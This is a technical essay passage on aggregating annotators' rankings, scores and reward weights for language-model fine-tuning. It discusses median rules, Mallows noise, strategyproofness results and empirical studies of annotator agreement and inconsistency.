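The simplest measure is the number of annotators the developer would have to remove for the remaining rankings to fit the axis. Black's proof still works with k such annotators if the number with peaks at the middle peak or further right exceeds a bare majority by at least k, and so does the number with peaks there or further left. The middle peak then still beats every other response. For example, suppose that three of 11 annotators have their peak at a, five at b and three at c. Eight have peaks at b or further right, and eight at b or further left. A bare majority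 is six, so b remains the Condorcet winner even if two annotators have rankings that don't fit.

Under Mallows noise, the number of annotators whose rankings are not single-peaked grows with the size of the crowd, so the noise is not a small departure in this sense. If the true ranking and the axis are both a, b, c, a ranking is not single-peaked when it puts b last. The share of annotators who do this is 29% at φ = 0.5 and 9% at φ = 0.1.

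A search for the best-fitting axis can also mislead. At φ = 0.5, the true axis doesn't fit the 2/7 of annotators who put b last, whereas an axis with a in the middle fails to fit only the 1/7 who put a last. With many annotators, the search therefore puts a, the truly best response, in the middle. The middle peak on this axis is also a, which is correct, but the axis reflects the pattern of annotators' mistakes, so the developer can't learn from it how cautious each response is.

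Sometimes the responses, rather than the annotators, keep the rankings from being single-peaked. If a moderately cautious answer contains an obvious factual error, everyone may rank it last, and dropping it can make the rankings single-peaked again. Or several answers may be equally cautious and differ only in style. If every annotator ranks them next to one another, the developer can treat them as one position on the axis, but will need another method to choose among them.

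Finding the smallest set of annotators to remove is NP-complete, while an efficient algorithm can find the smallest set of responses to remove. Both problems should be manageable for a developer with nine responses, because there are only 181,440 axes to try, counting an axis and its reverse as one.

### More than one dimension

Responses usually differ in several ways at once. Suppose we measure each response's length and formality as numbers, and each of three annotators prefers responses closer to their own ideal. Response a is at (0, 0), b at (4, 0) and c at (2, 3).

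| Annotator's ideal | Distance to a | Distance to b | Distance to c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | a, b, c |
| (3, 1) | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | b, c, a |
| (1, 2) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 | c, a, b |

This is a Condorcet cycle. Every annotator has a single ideal and likes responses less the further they are from it, yet no response beats both of the others.

The problem is worse if a language model can write a response at any point in the plane. Three annotators whose ideals do not lie on one line then never have a Condorcet winner. Their ideals form a triangle, and no point lies on all three sides, so every response lies off at least one side. The nearest point on that side is closer to the ideals at both ends, so two of the three annotators prefer it.

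Single-peakedness is also a weaker restriction when there are several axes. Its natural extension requires an annotator to prefer x to y whenever x lies between y and the annotator's favourite on every axis. Elkind and colleagues prove that every profile of up to four responses meets this condition with two suitably chosen axes, and every profile of up to 16 does with three. InstructGPT's contractors ranked lists of four to nine responses, so the condition would not exclude any possible profile of their rankings if three axes could be chosen freely.

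Replacing the axis with a tree keeps more of Black's result. For example, a plain answer might sit at the centre with three variants around it: one with more examples, one with more warnings and one with a joke. An annotator's ranking is single-peaked on this tree if the plain answer comes first or second, and the variants can come in any order. With an odd number of annotators, any profile that is single-peaked on a tree has a Condorcet winner. If each branch has an arrow from the response that the majority prefers to the other one, some response has only outgoing arrows, because a tree has no loops. That response beats each of its neighbours. Every annotator who prefers it to a neighbour also prefers it to everything beyond that neighbour, so it beats those responses too. Majority preferences among the other responses can still contain a cycle, so a tree guarantees a winner but not a full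 ranking.

### When the outcome is a whole ranking

So far we have assumed that annotators care about which response wins. They might instead care about the entire ranking that a developer derives from their reports. *Strategy-Proof Aggregation Rules in Median Semilattices with Applications to Preference Aggregation* (Savaglio and Vannucci, 2022) shows that a version of the median ranking is strategyproof if annotators' preferences over whole rankings are single-peaked. Because rankings don't all lie on a single axis, single-peakedness here requires a different definition of "between".

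Savaglio and Vannucci allow ties in the reports and in the result. We can describe each ranking by its cuts, the places where it separates a better group from a worse one. The ranking a, b, c has two cuts, one below a and one below the pair a and b. A ranking that ties b and c behind a has only the first. The distance between two rankings is the number of cuts that appear in one but not the other. A third ranking lies between them if it keeps every cut they share and has no cut that both lack. An annotator's preferences are single-peaked if they have one favourite ranking and never consider a ranking that lies between it and another to be worse than that other ranking.

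For an odd number of annotators, the ranking with the smallest total distance to the reports contains exactly the cuts that a majority of annotators report. These cuts are compatible because any two majorities share an annotator, whose ranking contains both cuts. A false report can only remove support from cuts the annotator believes in or add support to cuts they reject. The result of reporting honestly therefore lies between the annotator's own ranking and any result they could get by misreporting. Savaglio and Vannucci prove that, for an odd number of annotators, the median is the only strategyproof rule that treats annotators alike and, when the reports contain only two different rankings, always returns one of them.

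The result does not carry over directly to the median ranking based on Kendall distance. The proof requires any three rankings to have a compromise that lies between each pair of them. The three rankings in a Condorcet cycle have no such compromise unless ties are allowed, in which case it ranks all three responses equally.

The two medians can also differ when the majorities form no cycle. Suppose two annotators report a, b, c, one reports b, a, c, and two report c, a, b. The median ranking under Kendall distance is a, b, c, and four of the five annotators prefer a to b. But only two annotators report the cut that puts a alone on top. The only cut that a majority reports puts a and b above c, so the strategyproof rule leaves a and b tied.

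An annotator who cares mainly about which response comes first may not have single-peaked preferences over rankings, and can then gain by misreporting. For example, one of the two annotators who reported c, a, b could report a, c, b instead, adding the third vote for the cut below a. Response a would then come first alone instead of tying with b, the response this annotator likes least.

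## When is a median of scores or reward parameters justified?

Unlike rankings, scores and the weights inside a reward model record how much better one response is than another. A developer can take the median of either. As with rankings, one argument for the median is about how annotators err, and another is about what they could gain by misreporting.

### Laplace and Gaussian noise

Suppose a response has a true score θ, and n annotators independently report scores x₁ to xₙ, each equal to θ plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the log-likelihood is a constant minus a positive multiple of the sum of (xᵢ − θ)². The mean of the scores minimises that sum, so it is the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ.

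The Laplace distribution has the density

$$\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|x-\theta|/b},$$

where b sets the typical size of an error. The likelihood is highest where the sum of |xᵢ − θ| is smallest, so the most likely score is the median, just as the median peak was the most likely ideal under errors of this form. A developer doesn't need to know b, unless it differs between annotators. In that case each report gets a weight of 1/bᵢ, and the most likely score is a weighted median.

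In the running example, response b's most likely score is its mean of 6.6 under Gaussian noise and its median of 5 under Laplace noise. Reports further from the estimate have more influence on it under Gaussian noise, while all reports have equal influence under Laplace noise. Laplace errors are more often very small or very large than Gaussian errors. About 1.4% of Laplace errors exceed three standard deviations, compared with 0.27% of Gaussian errors.

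How much does the choice matter? The table gives the variance of each estimate, as a multiple of the variance of one annotator's error.

| Annotators | Mean, either noise | Median, Gaussian noise | Median, Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.449 | 0.319 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.287 | 0.176 |
| n, when n is large | 1/n | 1.57/n | 0.5/n |

In a large crowd, the median needs half as many annotators as the mean to reach the same precision under Laplace noise, but 57% more under Gaussian noise. With five annotators, the median's variance is only 12% lower than the mean's under Laplace noise, but 43% higher under Gaussian noise. A developer who has five scores per response and doesn't know the noise distribution would therefore do better with the mean, if precision were all that mattered.

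The stronger reason to use a median is that some reports may not come from either distribution. Suppose five annotators mean to score a response 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, but one reads the scale backwards and enters 1 instead of 9. The mean falls from 8.2 to 6.6, while the median stays at 8. Two bad reports out of five can't push the median outside the range of the other three, whereas only the limits of the scale restrict how far one bad report can move the mean.

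The median's protection is limited. If 20% of the annotators in a large pool always enter the top score, the median moves to the 62.5th percentile of the honest reports. Under Gaussian noise, that is about a third of a standard deviation too high, and adding annotators in the same proportions does not reduce the error.

A scale from 0 to 10 limits how far an outlier can move the mean, but the weights in a reward model have no such limit. Suppose an annotator picks the shorter response in all 20 of their comparisons. A Bradley–Terry fit with brevity as its only feature keeps improving as the weight on brevity grows, so the best weight is infinite unless the developer caps it. An infinite weight makes the mean useless, but in a median it counts only as one annotator who likes brevity.

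### How one annotator can steer the mean

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes taking medians of reward parameters to guard against manipulation by annotators. The paper assumes that each annotator i has a linear reward with their own weights θᵢ. The developer wants the policy (the language model's way of choosing responses) that gives the annotators the highest average reward.

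Its simplest example has two annotators and two features. Annotator 1 has weights (1, 0), annotator 2 has weights (0, 1), response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). If both annotators report honestly, the total reward is 1 for a and 3/4 for b, so the developer picks a, and annotator 1 gets 1/2. But if annotator 1 answers comparisons as if their weights were (1, −1), the reported totals become 1/2 for a and 3/4 for b. The developer then picks b, which gives annotator 1 a reward of 3/4 and annotator 2 nothing.

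A larger group does not prevent this. Suppose ten annotators each put a weight of 1 on helpfulness, and an eleventh cares only about a second feature. Response a has 1 unit of helpfulness, while response b has none but has 0.01 units of the second feature and 1.01 of a third, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh annotator claims a weight of 10 on the third feature, b's reported total is 10.1 against 10 for a. Choosing b lowers the group's true total from 10 to 0.01, and the eleventh annotator gains only 0.01. With a coordinate-wise median, the false claim has no effect because the median weight on the third feature is still zero.

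The paper proves that any strategyproof method, meaning one that rules out such tricks, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, where k is the number of annotators. The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each response gets its own feature, and each annotator values their favourite response at 1, their second favourite at almost 1 and the others at almost 0. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to rules that use chance, a strategyproof method must then follow a single annotator, choose between two fixed responses, or pick at random among such rules. Suppose it follows one annotator out of five, whose second favourite is everybody else's favourite. The chosen response has a total value of about 1, while that second favourite has a total value of almost 5. If the method instead chooses between two fixed responses, both can be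 worth almost nothing to every annotator.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

The paper avoids this result by assuming that the average feature values policies can produce form a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension per feature. This means the model can raise or lower the average value of each feature without changing the range available to any other. The problem used to prove the lower bound violates this assumption, because choosing one response more often means choosing another less often.

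The method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum-likelihood estimates), has four steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each annotator's own comparisons, giving an estimate of their weights.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, which contains the weights that are still plausible given the data. It is an ellipsoid, wide in directions that the annotator's comparisons hardly tested, and it shrinks in proportion to the square root of d/n for d features and n comparisons per annotator.
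3. Pick one plausible weight vector for each annotator and take the coordinate-wise median. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its average reward under the least favourable median in that set, and choose the policy with the highest score.

If the developer knew every weight exactly, the best policy in a box would turn a feature fully up if its median weight were positive and fully down if it were negative. With an odd number of annotators, the median has the same sign as most of their weights. The last two steps would therefore amount to a majority vote on each feature, and the sizes of the weights would make no difference.

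This also explains why misreporting doesn't help. An annotator in the majority on a feature already gets the most favorable result the model allows, and one in the minority cannot shift the median by exaggerating.

The argument fails when the feature vectors of the possible responses do not form a box. Suppose there are only two responses, a with features (1, 0) and b with features (0, 1), and three annotators have the weights (5, 4), (1, 0) and (2, 3). The first two annotators prefer a, but the coordinate-wise median is (2, 3), which favours b. The first annotator can make a win by falsely reporting their second weight as 1, which changes the median to (2, 1). Real features are often linked in this way. For instance, adding warnings to an answer makes it longer, so a model cannot give the most warnings and the fewest words.

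Even in a box, deciding each feature by majority may leave most annotators unhappy. Suppose that five annotators care equally about three features. Two want all three turned up, and the other three each want only one turned up, a different one for each annotator. Each feature then gets three of the five votes for turning it up. But the annotators who want only one feature turned up are outvoted on the other two, so all three of them would have preferred the opposite policy.

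### Why the guarantee against misreporting is only approximate

When the number of comparisons is limited, an annotator can benefit from exaggerating. Suppose there is one feature, which the model can set anywhere from −1 to 1, and the plausible weights of three annotators run from 0.1 to 0.5, from −0.1 to 0.3, and from −0.6 to −0.2. The plausible medians then run from −0.1 to 0.3. Setting the feature to 1 could lose as much as 0.1, and setting it to −1 could lose as much as 0.3, so the cautious choice is to leave it at 0. If the second annotator's true weight is 0.1, they would prefer a higher setting. If they exaggerate until their own range is 0.2 to 0.6, the plausible medians run from 0.1 to 0.5, and the model sets the feature to 1.

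The paper bounds what such a misreport can gain. With high probability it is at most a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where δ is the chance that the bound fails and κᵢ measures how poorly annotator i's comparisons cover the features that any policy might produce. Guarantees for this kind of training usually depend on coverage of the best policy alone. Here all policies matter, since a false report might lead to any of them. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound, but the constant can be large. It contains the factor 2 + e^R + e^(−R), where R is the largest reward the model allows. That is about 5 when R is 1 and about 150 when R is 5.

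The paper predicts that annotators who exaggerate would not harm the group, because they would keep the sign of each weight and only increase its magnitude. A clearer sign makes the cautious policy less likely to fail to use a feature on which the majority agrees.

Annotators may also cheat by putting in little effort, which is perhaps more likely among paid workers who don't care how the model turns out. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, models effort and honesty together. Taking the median of reward parameters gives annotators no incentive to read the responses carefully. If most annotators clicked at random, most of the fitted weights would be noise around zero, and so would their median.

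### The symmetry gap

The paper's other guarantee concerns the average reward of the chosen policy. When annotators report honestly, it claims that the shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + C_2\,k\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where C₁ is a constant and C₂ depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The second term comes from estimating the weights. The factor k makes it weak: with 100 annotators and 20 features, each annotator would have to make 200,000 comparisons just to bring k√(d/n) down to 1. It arises because the proof replaces the annotators' estimates one at a time and adds up the possible shifts. That is too cautious, since a median never moves further than the number that moved most, and a better proof could probably replace k with a factor that depends on the number of features.

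The problem is more serious for the first term, which is supposed to cover the difference between the median of the annotators' weights, which the method uses, and their mean, which determines the average reward. A lemma in the March 2025 preprint states that this difference shrinks towards zero as annotators are added if their weights are independent draws from a sub-Gaussian distribution (one whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's). Any distribution with a limited range is sub-Gaussian.

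This is false. For example, if a weight is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, the mean over a large crowd is close to 0.3 and the median is 0. Adding annotators only makes both values more certain. The proof goes wrong when it bounds the probability that one annotator's weight lies at least t from the mean on a given side. It treats this probability as far below one half, which would make a majority of annotators very unlikely to lie there, but in the example 70% of annotators have weights 0.3 below the mean.

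The error carries over to the guarantee. Suppose three annotators give humour a weight of +0.1 and two give it −1. The median is +0.1 and the mean is −0.34. If the model can set humour anywhere from −1 to 1, training it on the median weight turns humour fully up, for an average reward of −0.34. Turning it fully down would have given +0.34. The shortfall is 0.68, and it would still be 0.68 with five million annotators in the same proportions and perfect knowledge of their weights, even though the bound would then be close to zero.

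The lemma requires a population whose mean and median coincide and which has enough people near that point, such as a single cluster of moderate opinion. A symmetric distribution meets the first condition but not necessarily the second. Suppose half the population has a weight of −0.5 and the other half 1.5. The distribution is symmetric around 0.5, but the median of an odd number of annotators is always −0.5 or 1.5, depending on which camp has more members in the sample.

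The NeurIPS 2025 abstract of *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still claims that the method converges to the optimal policy as the numbers of annotators and samples grow. The only condition it mentions is policy coverage, which does not make a population symmetric.

The mean and median of any population differ by at most one standard deviation. If the mean weight on a feature is more than one standard deviation from zero, the median must have the same sign, and in a box the two lead to the same policy. A developer who has already fitted a model to each annotator can compute both and look at the features where the signs differ.

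The mean is not obviously the better choice on those features. It counts a weight of −1 as ten times as strong as one of +0.1, but a Bradley–Terry weight measures a preference relative to the annotator's own inconsistency. If carelessness doubles the noise in an annotator's choices, it halves all their weights, however much they care. The three annotators at +0.1 might be mildly in favour of humour, or strongly in favour and distracted. The median ignores this distinction, so it also ignores a minority that really would be ten times as badly off.

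### When annotators compete for influence

Two papers on repeated training appear to contradict the claim that medians encourage honesty. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) study annotators who give feedback over many rounds. For each pair of responses, an annotator reports the probability that the first is better. The developer combines the reports, updates the model, and then learns from customers' experience which response was preferred.

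They conclude that the median is not truthful in this setting. In equilibrium, all annotators report the same arbitrary number, which may be unrelated to what any of them believes.

The conclusion depends on the payoff. Hao and Duan describe annotators as wanting to pull the result towards their own preferences, but in the formal model each annotator maximises their cumulative weight in the aggregation. Under the median rule, an annotator therefore wants their own report to be the one selected, whatever its value. Suppose three annotators believe 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If they report these values, the median is 0.5 and the annotator at 0.9 gets no weight. If that annotator reports 0.5 instead, their report might be selected, although the result does not change.

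Moulin's theorem instead assumes that each annotator wants the result to be close to their own peak. *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) restates the theorem for reports between 0 and 1, with the same premise. An annotator who believes 0.9 and wants the result near 0.9 gains nothing by reporting 0.5. Hao and Duan's result shows that a median can fail when annotators compete for status or future work, as they might if a platform paid them according to how often their answer became the official one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because those annotators don't meet its premise.

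Laraki and Varloot also extend the median to annotators who are unsure of their scores. Suppose three annotators put the probability that a response is poor at 60%, 20% and 10%, and the probability that it is no better than fair at 90%, 70% and 30%. Taking the median at each threshold gives 20% and 70%, so the combined judgment is 20% poor, 50% fair and 30% good. No annotator can bring the combined probability at any threshold closer to their own by misreporting. The drawback is a lack of variety, because when the annotators can be ordered from harshest to most generous at every threshold, as here, the result is just the middle annotator's opinion.

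Hao and Duan's own method rewards accuracy. After each round, it multiplies an annotator's weight by 1 − α times the average squared difference between their reports and the outcomes, where α is a small step size. An annotator who believes 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 if they report 0.6 and 0.40 if they exaggerate to 1, so honest reporting keeps the most weight. The combined forecast's regret, which is its total squared error minus that of the best single annotator, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, while the median's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

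Hao and Duan's follow-up, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), considers questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a road is congested. They credit Moulin with showing that the median is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences. In their formal result about the median, they no longer call it untruthful and criticize only its regret, which can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even if everyone is honest. Later, however, they still group the median with methods that suffer from untruthful feedback.

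A simple example confirms the complaint about regret. If one annotator always knows the answer and two always report 0.5, the median is always 0.5. Its squared error is 0.25 in every round, or 250 after a thousand rounds, while the best annotator's is zero. This is the problem of unequal accuracy again, and weights solve it here because we can check each annotator's accuracy against the outcomes. But some weighting methods encourage dishonest reports. Hao and Duan show that Hedge, a standard method that shrinks weights exponentially with the squared error, encourages annotators to overstate their confidence.

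All of this requires an outcome to check reports against, such as a traffic sensor's measurement. No such outcome exists when annotators sincerely want different answers.

### Voting on responses instead of features

The assumption that features form a box is the weakest part of the case for a median of reward parameters. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find strategyproof rules that don't need this assumption. They still use linear rewards but describe a model by its effects on people instead of by its parameters.

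Let z be a choice between two responses that the deployed model will face, and let α_z be the difference between their features. A model with parameters θ picks the first response with probability σ(α_z · θ). Its impact is the vector

$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\alpha_z\left(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\right)\right],$$

the average amount of each feature that the model adds, compared with choosing at random. Annotator i's gain from the model is then θᵢ · ψ. Because this is linear in ψ, questions about who gains and who loses become questions about directions in the space of possible impacts.

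In this space, the developer can settle each choice z by a separate vote. Each annotator votes for the response their weights favour, and the developer can use majority rule or any other rule in which an extra vote for a response never counts against it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every such rule is strategyproof, because an annotator's total gain is a sum over the choices and a dishonest vote can't increase any part of that sum. They describe these rules as the counterpart of generalised median voter schemes, which extend Moulin's medians to several dimensions. With an odd number of annotators, a majority vote is the median of votes coded as +1 and −1.

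In the earlier example with two responses, the median of the weights chose b, although two of the three annotators preferred a. A vote on the responses themselves chooses a. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that some single setting of the parameters can match the votes' average impact, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, but one model may still be unable to follow the majority on every choice.

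Their main example is the random dictatorship, which settles each choice by following the preference of a randomly drawn annotator. With the humour weights of +0.1 for three annotators and −1 for two, it turns humour up 60% of the time and down 40%. Its average reward is −0.068, which is negative but better than the median's −0.34. The best policy gets +0.34. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how far, proportionally, a random dictatorship can fall short of the best policy. In the bad cases, as in this one, a small group that cares a great deal faces a large group that cares a little.

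They also find, surprisingly, that ordinary training on pooled labels can be strategyproof. This holds if annotators choose without error, label the same kinds of choices that the model will face, and each label the same share of every kind, because the trained model then has the same average impact as a random dictatorship. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that existing methods are not strategyproof, but it analyses different procedures. The methods that failed in that earlier paper estimate how strongly each annotator feels and then look for the best policy, so an annotator can gain by overstating a weight. With pooled, error-free labels, an annotator has one vote per comparison and cannot exaggerate the strength of a preference. The result also requires the model to keep choosing at random with the fitted probabilities. A developer who goes on to train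 the model to maximise the fitted reward, as in standard RLHF, loses the guarantee.

To see how much is lost in practice by requiring strategyproofness, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted separate weights to each participant in four datasets. Three cover moral or allocation decisions about kidney transplants, food donations and trolley problems. The fourth, Community Alignment, contains comparisons of language-model responses, and they used 2,387 of its annotators and 15 features. The random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible total in these datasets, because a minority with strong preferences did not usually face a majority with weak ones. On Community Alignment, however, some annotators were worse off than if the model had chosen at random, and this also happened under pooled training and under the policy with the highest total.

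These tests are encouraging for strategyproof rules, but they did not include a median of reward parameters or a majority vote on each choice. Both give a narrow majority everything it wants on a disputed point, while a random dictatorship gives the majority its way only slightly more than half the time, so the losses from a median or majority vote could be larger.

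## Do annotators' errors look like Mallows noise?

The median ranking is the one most likely to be the true ranking only if annotators make the kinds of mistakes the Mallows model describes. The model's predictions about those mistakes are specific, so anyone with enough rankings can check them.

Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and once we know the true ranking, the Mallows model fits all six frequencies with a single number, φ. Rankings with the same number of reversed pairs must be equally common. If the true ranking is a, b, c but annotators give b, a, c far more often than a, c, b, they either lean towards b or find a and b harder to tell apart than b and c, and the model allows for neither.

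Checking whether annotators' errors are independent requires several annotators and a known answer, because without the answer a shared mistake looks the same as correct agreement. If errors are independent and each annotator gets a pair wrong 20% of the time, two annotators should both get it wrong 4% of the time.

The Mallows model should also predict new rankings better than other models. One of these is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. The annotator picks a favourite, choosing each response with probability proportional to its strength, then picks again in the same way from the remaining responses. For three responses with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, this model gives nearly the same predictions as the Mallows model at φ = 0.5.

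| Reported ranking | Mallows, φ = 0.5 | Plackett–Luce, strengths 4, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| a, c, b | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| b, a, c | 19.0% | 22.9% |
| b, c, a | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| c, a, b | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| c, b, a | 4.8% | 4.8% |

To compare models fairly, a researcher fits each one to part of the data and checks which gives the remaining rankings a higher probability (the held-out likelihood). A mixture of Mallows models needs the same check, because its extra parameters let it fit the first part at least as well as a single Mallows model does, whether or not the groups are real. Even if annotators followed the Mallows model in the table exactly, a researcher would need about 280 rankings of the same three responses before the data were 20 times as probable under that model as under the best-fitting Plackett–Luce model. Preference datasets usually have a handful, so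 the researcher would have to pool many prompts and assume that φ is the same for all of them. MallowsPO was designed to avoid that assumption.

### From agreement to dispersion

Few preference datasets come with known answers, but many report how often two annotators agree. Under the Mallows model, this is enough to find φ. Two annotators agree on a neighbouring pair if both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability p, the agreement rate is

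$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}, \quad \varphi = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

InstructGPT's agreement rate of 73% gives an accuracy of 0.84 and a φ of 0.19. A φ of 0.5 would give an agreement rate of only 56%, so the earlier examples with φ = 0.5 look pessimistic.

They may not be, because the formula applies only to neighbouring pairs. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, so the 73% presumably includes pairs far apart in the true ranking, which are easy to agree on. The table shows the φ that would produce 73% agreement on average over different sets of pairs. The last column applies the earlier bound on how many annotators give a 95% chance of recovering the true ranking of three responses.

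| Pairs included in the 73% | φ | Accuracy on neighbours | Annotators sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours only | 0.19 | 84% | 18 |
| All pairs in rankings of four | 0.31 | 76% | 30 |
| All pairs in rankings of nine | 0.51 | 66% | 78 |

The conversion also assumes that every disagreement is an error. Suppose 84% of annotators really prefer a and 16% prefer b, and everyone misreports their preference 10% of the time. Then 77% of the reports favour a, and two annotators agree 65% of the time. From that agreement rate, the formula gives an accuracy of 77%, which is just the majority's share of the reports, and so an error rate of 23% instead of the actual 10%.

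Other violations make annotators look more accurate than they are. If half the comparisons are obvious and the other half are coin tosses, annotators are right 75% of the time and also agree 75% of the time, but the formula gives an accuracy of 85%. Shared errors have a similar effect. In the earlier example with shared traps, two annotators would agree 66% of the time, and the formula would give an accuracy of 78% when the true figure is 70%. A developer who knows only the agreement rate can't tell whether the resulting φ is too high or too low.

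Published figures can be even harder to interpret. HelpSteer3-Preference reports a weighted kappa of 0.89. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and the weighting gives partial credit for near misses. Entering 0.89 into the formula would give an accuracy of 94%, but that number would have no clear meaning, even without the filtering described earlier.

### Rankings with a known answer

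Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013), in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, avoided these problems by asking people to rank items whose correct order was known. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk ten cents to rank four items. Some ranked sliding-tile puzzles by the number of moves needed to solve them, for example 7, 10, 13 and 16. Others ranked pictures by the number of dots they contained, which was 200, 203, 206 and 209 in the hardest version and 200, 209, 218 and 227 in the easiest.

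Each task had four levels of difficulty, with 40 sets of items at each level. About 20 people ranked each set, producing around 6,400 rankings in total. The researchers then repeatedly drew groups of ten rankings and combined each group by several rules, including the median ranking, the Borda count and plurality, which counts only first places.

They had already run the same rules on simulated rankings of four items by ten voters. With Mallows noise, plurality was consistently the worst at finding the best item. Borda was nearly always the best, though the median ranking did slightly better when voters ordered neighbours correctly more than 60% of the time. When noise was high, Borda also got fewer pairs wrong over the whole ranking, even though the median ranking is the most likely one.

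When real people did the ranking, Borda was consistently among the rules that made the most mistakes in identifying the best item, and plurality was never the worst. The simulations were more accurate about how well the rules recover the whole order. As predicted, plurality did noticeably worse than Borda and the median ranking, but neither of those two was clearly better than the other.

Unequal effort could explain why plurality did so well. Suppose some workers rank perfectly and the rest guess at random. Each careful worker gives the best item a lead of one over the runner-up, whether we count first places, pairwise votes or Borda points. Each guesser changes that lead by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.7 first places, 1 pairwise vote or 1.8 Borda points. Guessing therefore affects plurality least and Borda most.

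This explanation fits the puzzles, which most workers compared quickly in their heads while a few wrote programs to solve them. It fits the dots less well, because workers could do little except look at the pictures. Mao and colleagues also found the dots result more surprising.

The experiment compared rules by accuracy, so it doesn't show which of the Mallows model's assumptions failed. The items in each set were evenly spaced, which made the assumption of equal reversal rates more plausible. AI responses may be unevenly spaced, with two differing by one misplaced comma and the next two by a dangerous medical error.

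### Annotators who contradict themselves

When one person gives the same response two different scores, the difference can't come from a disagreement between people. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such contradictions in two datasets. They argue that developers should ask whether annotators' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and they call such answers non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot, so their answers depend on the question's wording or on whatever they happen to notice.

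In PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100, the researchers found 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One person scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to mistakes in the task, such as giving a high score to a response that merely repeated the prompt, and one to a real but unsettled view.

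This classification matters because the Mallows model doesn't fit annotators with no opinion, who have no true ranking to depart from. But the labels depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. For example, they treated a contradiction about a greeting as a non-attitude because they couldn't imagine a preference that would explain it. The researchers also acknowledge that the 44 cases don't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes, since they include only large contradictions.

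An appendix gives a much higher figure for PRISM, where 55% of similar pairs are inconsistent. But it matches pairs by their prompts, and PRISM's annotators scored several responses to each prompt, so much of the 55% probably reflects real differences between the responses.

The second dataset allows a closer look at the noise. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) chose 150 prompts, deliberately including many borderline ones, and had 100 people rate all of them from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words, and found three such pairs.

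| Request | Mean rating, first wording | Mean rating, second wording | Annotators more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' education | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, many individuals changed their rating a lot, but the average hardly moved because their changes mostly cancelled out, as we would expect from noise with no systematic direction. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points. Either the wording swayed many annotators in the same direction, or they saw a difference between the requests that the researchers did not. If it was the wording, adding annotators would not remove the error. The amount of noise also depends on the content, with few large changes on the harmless question and many on the other two.

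Four other pairs of prompts differed in substance, and a researcher judged which prompt in each pair should count as more harmful. Annotators rated the other prompt as more harmful by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases, with rates from 3.0% to 11.2% depending on the pair. These are the study's closest figures to the reversal rates of the Mallows model, but they are a poor substitute because the study doesn't count reversals when the two ratings are within 15 points of each other, as they were in 65% of cases.

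Some of the differences between annotators in this dataset are not errors. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators gave lower ones. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits. A trait that raises all of a person's ratings equally leaves their ranking of the prompts unchanged, so it isn't evidence against the Mallows model. A trait changes the ranking if it makes some kinds of harm seem worse relative to others. Li and colleagues found small effects of this kind, for example on prompts involving harm to children.

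### Does inconsistency change the result?

The most quoted finding from Ghafouri and colleagues is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they sorted the *PluriHarms* prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance for the same number of their ratings, drawn at random}}.$$

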